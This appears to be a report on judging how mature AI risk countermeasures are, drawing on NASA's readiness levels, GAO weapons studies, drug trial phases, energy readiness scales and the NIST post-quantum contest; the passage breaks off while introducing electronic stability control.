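# How the Maturity of AI Risks and Countermeasures Is Judged, from Research to Mainstream Use

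## The six stages and the basic terms

Maturity assessment means judging how far a technology has progressed from an idea towards something people rely on. Space and defence engineers developed it for hardware, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) and to the measures meant to keep AI from doing harm. People nearly always use it to help make a decision. If somebody proposes a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, a funder has to decide whether to pay for a study of it, a company whether to try it on live traffic, and a legislature whether to require it. These decisions need different amounts of evidence, so a half-proven idea can be well worth studying even when making it compulsory would be a serious mistake.

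A countermeasure is a technical safeguard, company practice, law or institution meant to reduce an AI risk. This report divides its maturity into six stages: research, policy debate, pilot, early adoption, scaling and mainstream use. The scale is a working synthesis of three older bodies of work. No standards body has issued it, so anyone who uses it should be ready to defend a placement with evidence.

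### What counts as a countermeasure

The fullest classification of countermeasures so far is *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), by Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, a group at MIT and the University of Queensland. They collected 831 measures from 13 documents, including government guidance, academic reports and a Californian bill, and sorted 815 of them into four categories. Governance and oversight measures determine who inside an organisation is responsible for safety, and include anonymous channels for staff to report dangers. Technical and security measures, such as filters on inputs and outputs, act on the model or the computers it runs on. Operational process measures cover how a company tests, releases and monitors its systems, and include red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a safeguard fail. Transparency and accountability measures give outsiders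 information they would otherwise lack, for example through a model card, a document describing a model's purpose and limits.

Only 101 of the 815 countermeasures are technical. This matters when borrowing a scale from aerospace, because most of the countermeasures are not devices and there is no obvious laboratory in which to test them.

Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. "Countermeasure" is a looser term, which is useful because often nobody knows yet whether a measure reduces risk. It is also broader. The 13 documents deal mostly with what AI companies should do, and one of the 16 measures that did not fit the taxonomy was a proposal for national AI governance institutes.

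Countermeasures that share a name can differ in maturity. Saeri and colleagues found that documents use "red teaming" to refer to different activities done by different people. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) provides a clearer example in its study of twenty ways to govern AI models at inference, when they are answering requests. One of the twenty is signing records of what an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) has done. In the weaker form, the provider vouches for the record, and two of the three companies whose documentation Ansari examined most closely offer this. In the stronger form, an outsider could verify the record independently, but no company has deployed it. Raters therefore have to specify which version they are rating.

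### The six stages

| Stage | What is true of the countermeasure | An observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Research | People are still finding out whether it can work at all, through theory, simulation and laboratory tests. | A published result that others can check |
| Policy debate | Legislators, regulators or standards bodies are arguing over whether to encourage or require it. | A bill, consultation or hearing that names it |
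| Pilot | One or a few organisations are trying it under realistic or real conditions, within limits, in order to learn. | A trial with a defined scope and a report of results |
| Early adoption | A few organisations rely on it in ordinary operation. | It stays in service after the trial ends |
| Scaling | Use is spreading to organisations with less skill, less money or less enthusiasm than the first ones. | Newcomers can buy it or follow a standard instead of building their own |
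| Mainstream use | Most of the organisations that could use it do so as a matter of course. | Customers, insurers or inspectors ask for an explanation when it is missing |

The signs give people who disagree about a placement something to look up, but a single sign is not enough to settle it. Settling it requires a gate, the evidence that must exist before a countermeasure counts as having reached the next stage. The idea comes from the management of large engineering projects. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes "stage gates" at which a project must produce test reports, data analysis and similar documents before its managers commit more money.

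### Does it work, is it on the agenda, who uses it?

Readiness scales rate how well something works. The best known is the nine technology readiness levels (TRLs), which began at the US space agency NASA. The table below shortens the wording of NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* and adds a right-hand column from this report's synthesis. A "relevant environment" means test conditions that reproduce the most important features of real use. An "operational environment" is the real setting, with real users, loads and attackers.

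| TRL | What the developers have achieved | Rough stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | Research |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or an application | Research |
| 3 | Proved the concept for the critical function | Research |
| 4 | Made components work in a laboratory | Research |
| 5 | Made components work in a relevant environment | Research |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment | Pilot |
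| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment | Pilot |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it by test | Early adoption |
| 9 | Operated the actual system successfully in real use | Early adoption |

Three of the six stages are missing from the right-hand column. Policy debate is missing because an argument about a countermeasure can start at any level, including level 1. Scaling and mainstream use are missing because the scale ends before them. TRL 9 means that a thing works in operation, regardless of how many people operate it. NASA accepts the documented results of a single mission as evidence for level 9, and GAO observes that NASA may build only one product and never go into production. ISED Canada, the Canadian federal department for industry, says the whole scale covers stages of "pre-commercial development". So a safeguard that has run well for a year at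 one frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) may qualify for TRL 9 but be no further along than early adoption.

The second stage, policy debate, comes from models of the policy process. Political scientists commonly divide policy-making into setting the agenda, drafting options, deciding, carrying out the decision and reviewing it. Policy debate covers the steps up to the decision. Once a law requires companies to use a countermeasure, the number and type of users change, so the evidence belongs under scaling. The policy debate stage measures attention, since a proposal can reach a parliamentary committee without any test results.

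For the upper stages the source is Everett Rogers, an American rural sociologist whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) drew together more than 500 studies of how new practices spread, among them research on Iowa farmers who took over a decade to go over to hybrid seed corn. Rogers sorted people by how early they adopt. *Choosing a nursing specialty*, a survey of nursing students that uses his scheme, gives the five categories and their shares:

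- innovators, 2.5%
- early adopters, 13.5%
- early majority, 34%
- late majority, 34%
- laggards, 16%

These shares are closer to a definition than a finding. The encyclopedia entry *Everett Rogers* explains that they come from dividing a bell curve of adoption dates by standard deviations from the mean. Innovators adopt more than two standard deviations before the average date, and early adopters between two and one before it. The early majority adopts within one standard deviation before the average, and the late majority within one after it. Any innovation whose adoption dates follow a bell curve will therefore produce roughly the same shares.

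Marketing Dictionary's *Adopter Categories* also points out that Rogers's percentages are shares of those who adopt, not of everyone who could, and that experts disagree widely over the exact shares. In an invented industry of 200 companies where only 40 ever install a certain safeguard, Rogers's shares would give one innovator, five or six early adopters, about 27 companies in the two majorities and about six laggards. The other 160 companies, which have no safeguard at all, matter most to someone worried about the harm. The six-stage ladder therefore measures use against everyone who could adopt, keeping Rogers's insight that later users differ from earlier ones but dropping his cut-offs.

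The scheme carries over from devices to rules. *Adoption and diffusion of zoning bylaws banning fast food drive-through services* applies the five categories to Canadian municipalities, treating the bylaw as the innovation. It notes that some laggards may adopt only when a higher authority makes them. AI laws and company policies can spread from one place to the next in the same way.

### Maturity, effectiveness and importance

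Maturity is how far the evidence shows a countermeasure has progressed towards dependable, general use. Effectiveness is how much it reduces the risk when it is in place. Importance is how much depends on it, given the size of the risk and whether anything else could do the same job. People often confuse these terms, usually by treating "widely used" as if it meant "works" or "matters".

Readiness scales were not designed to measure the other two. GAO states that a readiness assessment, the documented review that assigns a level, does not assign a risk level to a project or judge whether it will meet its performance goals. To leave the middle levels of NASA's scale, a technology must produce test results that agree with its developers' predictions. A filter that is expected to stop half of all attacks meets this criterion if it does stop half, whether or not that is enough.

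A countermeasure can be mature without being effective against every adversary, as Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms show. Fifteen of them have the top readiness rating, "currently deployable", which means that the underlying technology is in commercial production at a major provider. Ansari then rated all twenty against twelve adversaries, which combine four roles, such as the company serving the model or the person using it, with three levels of capability. These adversaries make up a threat model, which specifies who or what a countermeasure must withstand and with what resources. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

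Output filtering is in production at all three of the companies examined most closely. It is rated adequate against two of the twelve adversaries, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five. Logging which sources a model retrieved and cited is also in production at all three, but is rated adequate against none. Hardware attestation, in which a sealed part of a chip certifies which model ran, has a lower readiness rating, "near-term", but is rated adequate against two adversaries, partly adequate against six and inadequate against only one. On these ratings, hardware attestation is, if anything, stronger than the two more mature countermeasures. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, so small differences are weak evidence. A second rater reviewed the readiness ratings of seven mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

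Effectiveness does not guarantee use either. Rogers described a two-year campaign to persuade the villagers of Los Molinos, in Peru, to boil their drinking water. Boiling is a well-established way to kill germs, but the villagers regarded boiled water as something for the sick, and the campaign largely failed. A proven countermeasure never got past the pilot stage there. The stage a countermeasure has reached therefore depends on the place and the group of possible users being considered.

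Importance is the easiest of the three to misjudge, because it is easily confused with how often a measure is mentioned. Saeri and colleagues classified 127 of their measures as testing and auditing and only nine as model alignment, the techniques for making a model follow human intentions. These counts don't measure how much audits matter relative to alignment. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency may not reflect importance or rate of adoption, and their taxonomy does not evaluate effectiveness or cost.

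One remedy is a readiness profile, which lists separate scores for several dimensions of readiness. *RAIL* (2026), which includes a survey of readiness scales for AI, finds that the field is moving in this direction, from a single technical score towards scales that also cover data, governance and human factors.

### Two ratings, and no fixed order

A risk and its countermeasure need separate ratings. A company may have a well-tested off-switch for a failure that nobody has observed outside a laboratory, while the only work on countering a harm with thousands of documented victims may be a few research papers. One combined score would hide both situations. The first calls for better evidence about the risk, and the second calls for faster work on the countermeasure. Rating each countermeasure alongside its risk also forces people to say which risk they have in mind. Four of the 13 documents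 that Saeri and colleagues examined proposed measures without linking them to any risk.

The six stages follow the order in which evidence and use would ideally build up, but real countermeasures often depart from it. Output filters, for example, skipped a stage. Ansari reviewed three sets of rules that single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them: the EU's AI Act, a US executive order since revoked, and a British code of practice still taking shape. None of them attaches a duty to inference, where filters and off-switches operate, but companies put both into production without waiting for one. Legislators may still have raised the subject, since the review covered only three texts.

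Legal requirements can also come before the technology is ready. No provider in Ansari's evidence offers a measurement of the energy used by each request to a model, and Ansari rates that mechanism "speculative", the lowest grade. Ansari still expects the EU's reporting rules for data centres to require it in the near term.

Movement between stages can also go backwards. One scale that *RAIL* describes, the Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, includes "switchbacks", which are formal returns from a higher level to a lower one. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes a readiness framework for military AI, warns that without strong governance a system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" later. The same can happen to a safeguard whose test results date from weaker models or less practised attackers. Lowering its rating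 because the old evidence no longer applies is a downgrade, and it can be the right decision even if the safeguard itself hasn't changed.

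## How NASA's readiness scale began, spread and was tested

### From flight checks to nine levels

Before a spacecraft or aircraft takes off, engineers hold a flight readiness review to check that it is fit to fly. In 1969, while NASA was planning a space station to follow the Apollo programme, someone suggested a similar review of whether the technology to build it existed. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces the readiness scale to this suggestion. NASA never built that station, but the idea survived, and Stan Sadin at NASA headquarters devised a scale in 1974. In 1989 he and two colleagues published a version with seven levels.

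NASA developed the scale because its missions kept failing to take up technology from its research projects. When managers compared successful transfers with failed ones, they found that the research teams behind the successes had brought their work closer to flight readiness. The labels in use at the time, such as "feasibility" and "development", were too vague to show this difference. The scale's seven levels, which ran from observing basic principles to validating a system in space, gave researchers and mission managers a shared way to describe how far a technology had been developed and tested.

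The 1989 version also included rules for its use. Electronic circuitry could fly at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, while a propulsion system needed at least level 6 and preferably level 7. General research programmes worked on levels 1 to 4 and more focused ones on levels 3 to 7. Because these ranges overlapped, a technology did not have to move from one kind of programme to the other at a single fixed point.

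John Mankins, also at NASA, added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s. His 1995 white paper described all nine levels, with examples of technologies at each and the typical cost of reaching it. The cost rises steeply from level 3 and peaks at level 8. In 2008 a chief scientist at Boeing reviewed the company's record and concluded that most projects reach TRL 6 before committing a tenth of their funds, so a project at level 6 of 9 may look two-thirds finished when nearly all of its spending is still to come.

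### The 1999 study of 23 technologies

In the late 1990s the US Department of Defense planned to raise its annual spending on new weapons by 40 percent, to about $60 billion. Its weapons had a long record of arriving late and over budget, so a Senate subcommittee asked GAO what the department could learn from successful companies. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) used NASA's scale to answer the question.

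GAO visited six companies known for developing advanced products quickly and picked five weapon programmes, some of which had run into trouble. Of the 23 technologies it analysed, 19 belonged to the weapon programmes, three to Ford and one to the satellite maker Hughes. GAO asked the managers of each technology what level it had reached when it entered product development or, for the weapons, when the programme began. The answers ranged from TRL 2 to TRL 9.

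One explanation of the levels follows an imaginary aircraft radio as it gets closer to the finished product and is tested in conditions closer to real use. The radio reaches TRL 3 when analysis and some tests of its elements, such as a circuit, support the idea. At TRL 5 engineers have wired hand-built parts together on a sheet of plywood, and the result may work like a radio but not look like one. At TRL 6 a generic model works in a laboratory. At TRL 7 the radio has a case close to the final design and works aboard a stand-in for the intended aircraft. At TRL 8 it has its final form and passes tests in the real cockpit with the equipment it has to work with. It reaches TRL 9 after several successful test missions.

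After the leading companies translated their own rules into TRLs, most turned out to require TRL 8 before they let a new technology into a product. Space technology was an exception, which developers generally accepted at TRL 6, the highest level they could reach without going into space. Ford worked on voice-activated controls for more than ten years before putting them into the 1999 Jaguar. The Jaguar team rejected a night-vision system, even though it had reached TRL 8, because it missed its cost target.

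Several weapon programmes had started much lower. The Army's "brilliant anti-armor submunition" (BAT) was supposed to find tanks and other vehicles from a long way off by their sound. When the programme began, this targeting technology existed only in paper studies, and the Army did not build a prototype of it until more than six years later. GAO gave cost and schedule results for four products:

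| Product | Key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter (Army) | Two at TRL 5, three at TRL 3 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT (Army) | One at TRL 2, four at TRL 3 | 88% | 62% |
| HS-702 satellite (Hughes) | One at TRL 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar (Ford) | Two at TRL 8 | None | None |

GAO explained that the same setback costs more the later it comes. When a sensor fails in a laboratory, a small team loses some time, but by product development a large engineering workforce is already in place to design and build the product around it. The department tended to have these late, expensive failures because its research organisations usually had no money to take a technology past TRL 5. To get further, a technology had to join a weapon programme, and new programmes won funding by promising performance that nothing else could match.

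GAO recommended that the department adopt TRLs or a similar method and require roughly TRL 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon. It wrote that the levels were not absolute rules, and that a lower one could be acceptable when a programme had enough time and money to finish the work. Héder therefore overstates the recommendation in describing it as a prohibition on anything below TRL 7. GAO also wanted senior officials to support programme managers who refused immature technology. The department broadly agreed with the recommendations but replied that its managers could already turn technologies down, although GAO had found that inflexible performance requirements often left them no choice.

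### How much the study proves

The pattern in the table is strong but rests on only four products. Both failures were Army weapons and both successes were commercial, so the effect of readiness can't be separated from other differences between the Army and companies like Ford. GAO also scored the commercial technologies at the start of product development but the military ones at programme launch, which usually comes several years earlier. Some of the gap in readiness may simply reflect the earlier measurement.

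Another weakness is that managers scored their own technologies after they had seen how things turned out. A manager whose programme had doubled in cost had a reason to remember the technology as immature. GAO also collected technical reports and risk documents, which may have limited this bias, but the managers still gave the scores themselves. GAO deliberately chose successful firms and a mixture of military programmes, so the 23 cases cannot show how often immature technology leads to an overrun in general.

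Some of the evidence is stronger. Two military programmes, the Virginia-class submarine and an amphibious assault vehicle, began with most of the technologies GAO examined at TRL 6 or above. In 1999 both were within 15 percent of their cost and schedule estimates, though GAO thought it too early to include them in its table. The most useful comparison is within the Comanche programme, whose technologies shared an Army sponsor and a budget. The rotor and engine started at TRL 5 and caused relatively few problems. The integrated avionics and an infrared night-vision sensor started at TRL 3, and about ten years later neither had passed TRL 5. That difference is harder to blame on bad management alone, although GAO attributed the Comanche's overruns partly to changes in its scope, funding and pace.

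The study gives good reason to think that immature technology causes trouble, but it cannot show how much trouble to expect at each level or whether TRL 7 is the right place for a gate.

### A legal requirement, one level lower

The department took up the scale anyway. A timeline by Linick (2017) lists a memorandum endorsing TRLs for new programmes in 2001 and legislation in 2006. Under the law, the department must certify that a major programme's technology has worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to TRL 6, before the programme can be approved to start engineering and manufacturing development, a step known as Milestone B. A programme counts as major if it spends more than $300 million on research and development or $1.8 billion on procurement, in 1990 dollars, according to Kamp and Malalla's *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution* (2019).

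NASA had used the scale to organise handovers between its own teams, but in US defence it now helped decide whether a contractor's project could move on to a far more expensive phase. The level required by law is one below the level GAO proposed for roughly the same point. In GAO's radio example, a model that works in the laboratory would meet the legal requirement, while GAO wanted to see it work aboard an aircraft. In its annual reviews of weapon programmes, GAO still counts a system's technology as mature only if every critical technology has reached at least TRL 7. About 54 percent of the programmes that Kamp and Malalla studied met that standard.

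Major programmes still ran late. In 2013 GAO reported that they were delivering their first usable capability an average of 27 months, or 37 percent, behind schedule. Schedules slip for many reasons, and nobody knows how late the programmes would have been without the law, so that figure alone can't show that the law failed.

### Do the levels predict delay and cost?

Some of the tests of the scale against outcomes used NASA's own projects. In 2001 two researchers, Lee and Thomas, used data from 28 NASA programmes to model how costs grew. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, took the same 28 programmes and compared their readiness at the start with how late they finished. They measured slippage as the extra time a programme took, divided by the time originally planned, so a four-year project that took six years had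 slipped by 50 percent. The average fell at every step up the scale:

| TRL at start | Average schedule slip |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 8 | 7% |

Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages in which the expected slip, as a fraction of the planned time, is 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL), so each extra level cuts the expected slip by about 43 percent. The curve accounts for 94 percent of the variation between the five averages, which is a weaker result than accounting for 94 percent of the variation between the 28 programmes. With about six programmes per level, one badly delayed programme could change an average a lot. The sharp drop between levels 5 and 6 favours the threshold in US law, but it could be due to chance.

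Individual programmes varied widely around the averages. At every level, including TRL 4, at least one finished almost exactly on time, while the worst slips were around two and a half times the average. Dubos and colleagues were surprised that some programmes at the low levels finished on time. They guessed that the planners had allowed plenty of spare time, but could not confirm this from the data. Because of this spread, they advised planners to give decision-makers the probability of missing various dates instead of a single date, and to leave a larger margin when the technology is less mature.

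Giving a whole programme one score is also a problem. Dubos and colleagues took Lee and Thomas's cost-weighted average of the levels of a programme's components and rounded it down. They argued that cheap components are unlikely to delay the schedule. That may usually be true, but a cheap part that everything else depends on would barely affect the score. *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, a 2011 paper in the *Journal of Spacecraft and Rockets*, later re-examined several of their assertions, including how they modelled delay.

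The results for weapons are less clear-cut. *Empirical Assessment Of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost* (2012), a preliminary analysis by Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, covered 32 weapon systems chosen at random from 54 for which GAO's annual reports held enough data. Eight came from each of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and eight were run jointly. The researchers grouped the systems by how mature their technology was at the start and fitted the same type of curve. It appeared to explain 99 percent of the variation in both delay and unit-cost growth up to the design review.

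Later research did not support the finding on cost. Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, concluded that technology maturity affects schedules but not costs. Design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, affected both. *Application of System Maturity Level to Cost and Schedule Risk*, a dissertation on major defence programmes, likewise reports that earlier research had demonstrated a link between technology maturity and schedule, but not between a system's overall technology maturity and cost growth. A near-perfect fit to grouped data can therefore be misleading, so the 94 percent in the NASA study also warrants caution.

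Katz's dissertation, which shares its title with the 2015 paper, separates GAO's guidance on maturity from the department's. Following GAO's guidance on technology was associated with smaller delays, but Katz found a lack of evidence that the department's guidance affected cost or schedule. This weakens the case for a legal gate set at TRL 6, though it does not prove that the lower standard is useless.

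All of these studies are observational. Programmes that start with immature technology are often the most ambitious, and they might also run late for that reason. A low TRL can fairly be read as a warning of delay, with wide variation between projects, but it is unproven as a predictor of cost.

Other researchers doubt the value of the rating itself. Kamp and Malalla cite 2014 work by Bailey and colleagues, which describes readiness assessments as qualitative and subjective, and which found that the engineering activities underlying an assessment predicted a programme's quality and performance, while the assessment did not. However, some of that engineering may get done only because a rating is required. Kamp and Malalla also cite Conrow's 2011 point that a level alone doesn't show how hard it will be to reach the next one. Two technologies at TRL 5 may need very different amounts of work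 to reach TRL 6.

### From space hardware to grant applications

The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted the scale in the mid-2000s and stayed close to NASA's definitions. Its 2008 handbook reused NASA's drawing of the levels as a thermometer and added an assessment procedure and advice on software. According to ESA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, the agency evaluates each technology project against the parameters for each level and then assigns a rating. In 2013 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 16290, a standard for space systems that gives three examples for each level and lists the documented achievements that an assessor should look for. ESA replaced its definitions with those in the standard, while NASA kept its own.

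The European Union wanted the scale for something else. In 2011 an expert group made up of representatives of large industries reported that Europe was good at research but poor at turning it into products, a gap often called the "valley of death". Many of the companies in these industries already had to use TRLs as suppliers to ESA or to armed forces. The group recommended that the EU apply the scale throughout its research funding, and by 2014 it had reached Horizon 2020, the EU's main research programme. (EURAXESS, the EU's information service for researchers, dates its introduction in EU projects to 2012.)

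Horizon 2020 used the levels to define which projects a call for proposals would fund. A call on paper-based electronics, for example, was for projects that would start at TRL 3 and aim for TRL 5. The energy chapter used three different ranges for different technologies, and the health chapter did not use TRLs at all. EURAXESS stresses that the level is "self-declared" and may differ from sector to sector. Because applicants declare their own level, those who need to be at TRL 5 to qualify for a grant have an incentive to claim it.

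Héder argues that the scale lost much of its substance between NASA and the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. NASA, the US defence department and private companies had developed guidelines for assessors and used assessors from outside the project team. Apart from space, weapons and to some extent software, the fields that Horizon 2020 funded had no such guidelines, so nobody could settle a dispute over a rating. The EU's version also lacked the different thresholds for different kinds of component and the overlap between programmes. GAO and NASA had both found that technology was best handed over late, at around TRL 7, but EU calls could start and end at almost any level.

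Funding did not match the levels either. One Horizon 2020 scheme offered grants of at most €3 million to take a technology from about TRL 6 to TRL 9, although Boeing's projects had spent about 90 percent of their funds on that stretch. Héder also complains that the expert group treated every abandoned project as a failure. NASA's 1991 plan assumed that managers would end enough projects each year to free 15 to 20 percent of the basic research budget for new ones. Héder calculates that if 10 percent of technologies drop out at each of the eight steps from TRL 1 to TRL 9, 43 percent reach the top. If 20 percent drop out at each step, 17 percent do.

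Héder studied policy documents rather than the policy's results, because hardly any of the affected projects had finished by 2017. He acknowledges that it was too early to tell whether the change had done good or harm, so his warning that it would probably do harm is a forecast. But he also thinks that a common vocabulary could help a continent with many engineering cultures to cooperate, and that a proper assessment at each level would force many fields to test and document more than they do. He recommends keeping the scale and writing guidelines for each field.

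Two of his objections apply wherever people use the scale. One is that components that are ready individually may not work together. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because some components used metric units and others imperial ones, even though the technologies had high TRLs. Researchers have since proposed an integration readiness level for the connections between technologies.

The scale also has no way to record a technology becoming less ready. It was developed for spaceflight, and space hardly changes, whereas the environment in which software has to work does. Héder's example is SHA-1, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file so that people can detect tampering. When it was new, even well-funded governments could not produce two files with the same fingerprint. By 2015 doing so cost around $100,000 in rented computing, and a technology that had reached TRL 9 was obsolete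 even though nobody had changed it. Héder concludes that a TRL for information technology means little unless it comes with a date and a description of the environment in which it holds.

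## Ladders used in medicine, energy, cryptography and car safety

NASA's scale doesn't require a control group or tests against an opponent, and it ends once a technology works in operation. Drug trials compare a treatment with a control group, and public code-breaking contests invite outsiders to attack a code. Energy agencies have added levels for what happens after a technology works, and the history of one car safety system shows how evidence from early use can justify a legal requirement.

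### Drug trials and the control group

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people before a regulator decides whether doctors may prescribe it. Phase I usually involves a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and tests whether the drug is safe enough to keep studying and at what dose. In phase II, researchers typically give it to up to a few hundred patients and look for side effects and signs that it works. Phase III involves hundreds or thousands of patients. Researchers normally assign them at random to the drug or a comparison, such as a placebo or the existing treatment, and they name in advance the outcome they will use to judge the drug.

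A technology can move up NASA's scale by working as its developers predicted. A phase III trial also estimates what would have happened without the drug, because many patients recover anyway.

*Why are clinical development success rates falling?* by Norstella, which sells pharmaceutical data, gives pass rates for 2014 to 2023. The table applies these rates to 100 drugs that enter phase I.

| Hurdle | Pass rate | Drugs remaining |
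|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 47 |
| Phase II | 28% | 13.2 |
| Phase III | 55% | 7.2 |
| Regulatory review | 92% | 6.7 |

Drugs fail at the highest rate in phase II, where about 34 of the 47 that enter drop out. About six of the remaining 13 fail in phase III, despite having passed two rounds of human trials.

Older figures are somewhat higher. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* reports an analysis of 7,455 drug programmes from 2006 to 2015 that put the chance of approval at 9.6 percent overall and 6.2 percent for psychiatric drugs. That analysis and Norstella's are both linked to the same commercial database, so they are not fully independent. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) warned that earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples selected by the industry. They used trial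 records for more than 21,000 compounds, and several of their results differed significantly from those published earlier. The exact overall rate is therefore uncertain.

Companies also abandon drugs that haven't failed a test, because they run out of money, can't recruit enough patients or see a competitor get ahead. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites better evidence of how often treatments don't work. In a review of 640 phase III trials, 54 percent of the treatments failed, and inadequate efficacy accounted for 57 percent of the failures. So about three in ten of the treatments that had looked good enough for a large and expensive trial turned out not to work well enough.

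An example with invented numbers helps explain why. Suppose that ten of 100 candidates work, and that an early test passes 80 percent of those ten but also 5 percent of the other 90 by luck. It will pass eight good candidates and four or five useless ones, so more than a third of the "promising" results will be wrong. This problem affects any field in which most ideas don't work and early tests are small. A single encouraging laboratory result for an AI safeguard deserves suspicion for the same reason.

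### Energy scales that continue after level 9

A power source that works may still cut no emissions if nobody buys it, so the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, uses a scale with 11 levels. The lower levels resemble NASA's and run from an initial idea through larger and larger prototypes. Level 8 is the first commercial plant of its kind. At level 9 the technology is on sale but needs improvement to stay competitive, at level 10 it still needs work to fit into the wider energy system, and at level 11 its growth is predictable.

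As a result, "level 9" implies a commercially available product on the IEA's scale but not on NASA's. Anyone comparing two ratings has to check which scale the assessors used.

The Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA) keeps NASA's nine technology readiness levels (TRLs) and adds a separate Commercial Readiness Index (CRI). ARENA's *Technology and commercial readiness tools* offers both scales to companies applying for its grants. The European Science-Media Hub's *Technological and commercial readiness* describes the index's six levels. Level 1 needs only a product design, some market analysis and a business plan, so a technology can reach it long before TRL 9. Levels 2 to 4 are a commercial trial, manufacturing ready for wider distribution, and several commercial applications. At level 5, competition drives widespread use, and at level 6 the technology is "bankable", meaning that investors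 treat it as an asset with a stable value.

Assessors use the US Department of Energy's (2023) Adoption Readiness Levels (ARLs) alongside TRLs. They rate 17 risks that could stop private companies from taking up a technology, in four areas: whether the product offers good value, whether the market will accept it, whether the necessary supplies and workers exist, and whether society and the law will allow it. They then convert the ratings into a score from 1 to 9. However, the *Adoption Readiness Levels (ARL) Framework* says the value of the exercise lies in the separate ratings, because they show exactly what is blocking adoption. A shortage of trained installers and a restrictive planning law might produce the same overall score but need different remedies.

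Large solar farms show how ratings on two of these scales can differ. They fit level 10 under the IEA's definitions because they are commercial, but their output varies with the weather and grids need storage and other changes to absorb more of it. On the CRI, they fit level 6, the top, in countries where banks routinely finance them. In a country that has just opened its first solar farm as a commercial trial, the same panels would be at CRI 2. These placements are illustrative, and an assessor could defend others, but they show that a market rating must specify the place it applies to.

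Adding levels to a ladder doesn't by itself speed up adoption. The IEA has observed a mismatch between how fast energy technologies develop and the ability of companies and households to deploy them.

### Cryptography and years of open attack

Many secure internet connections start with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if somebody is listening. A large quantum computer could break the versions in common use. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit replacements that would withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Alagic, Apon and colleagues (2022), in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, and Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025), in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*,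 record what happened next:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | NIST accepted 69 of 82 submissions |
| January 2019 | 26 candidates advanced |
| July 2020 | 15 candidates advanced, seven of them as finalists |
| July 2022 | NIST chose four for standards and kept four others under study |
| August 2024 | NIST published the first three standards |
| March 2025 | NIST chose a fifth algorithm, HQC |

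NIST posted the candidates' full specifications online, and anyone could try to break them. Security counted most in its decisions, followed by speed and size. In the later rounds it let teams make only minor changes, so a year of failed attacks on one version was still evidence that the next was secure.

Counting HQC, NIST chose five of the 69, or about 7 percent. The resemblance to the figure for drugs is a coincidence, because NIST turned down several sound designs. For example, it remained confident in the security of Classic McEliece but doubted that many people would use it. Classic McEliece's public keys take up at least 261,000 bytes, compared with about 2,200 for the smallest HQC key. NIST also turned down NTRU, an algorithm that had resisted attack since 1996, and chose another from the same mathematical family.

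The most instructive candidate is SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key. It was slow but had very small keys, and its underlying method dated from 2011. In their 2022 report, Alagic and colleagues called SIKE promising but said it needed further study because it was still fairly new. They knew that each user had to reveal some extra mathematical information, which researchers had used to weaken some variants of the method, but none of those attacks had affected SIKE itself.

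NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that used the extra information to recover the secret key. Sutherland (2022) gives the running times in the slides *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*. The attack broke the weakest version of SIKE in under an hour and the strongest in about 20 hours. On a single processor core, it took less than five minutes to solve a practice version for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize. The attack did not need a quantum computer. The SIKE team acknowledged the break and advised against using the method.

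The competition did its job, because SIKE failed before it became a standard. But SIKE had survived more than four years in the competition, and the method behind it had been public for 11 years. A long record of failed attacks is good evidence of security, but a new attack can quickly overturn it. How much weight the record deserves depends on how many capable people have tried and how well they understand the underlying problem. NIST later picked HQC partly because it relies on different mathematics from the key-agreement method already chosen, so one discovery is less likely to break both.

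A selected algorithm can still take years to become a finished standard. NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a web page last updated in June 2026, lists the Falcon standard as still in development, nearly four years after NIST selected Falcon. NIST is running another contest for digital signatures, which let people check who sent a message. In May 2026, after 18 months of public attack and testing, it advanced nine candidates to the next round, according to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST advances nine post quantum digital signature candidates to third evaluation round*.

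### Stability control, from option to legal duty

Electronic stability control (ESC) helps a driver keep control of a skidding car by braking individual wheels automatically. Mercedes-Benz began selling it in 1995 and other manufacturers followed, although no US law required it. For years, similar cars with and without ESC were on American roads, so researchers could compare them.

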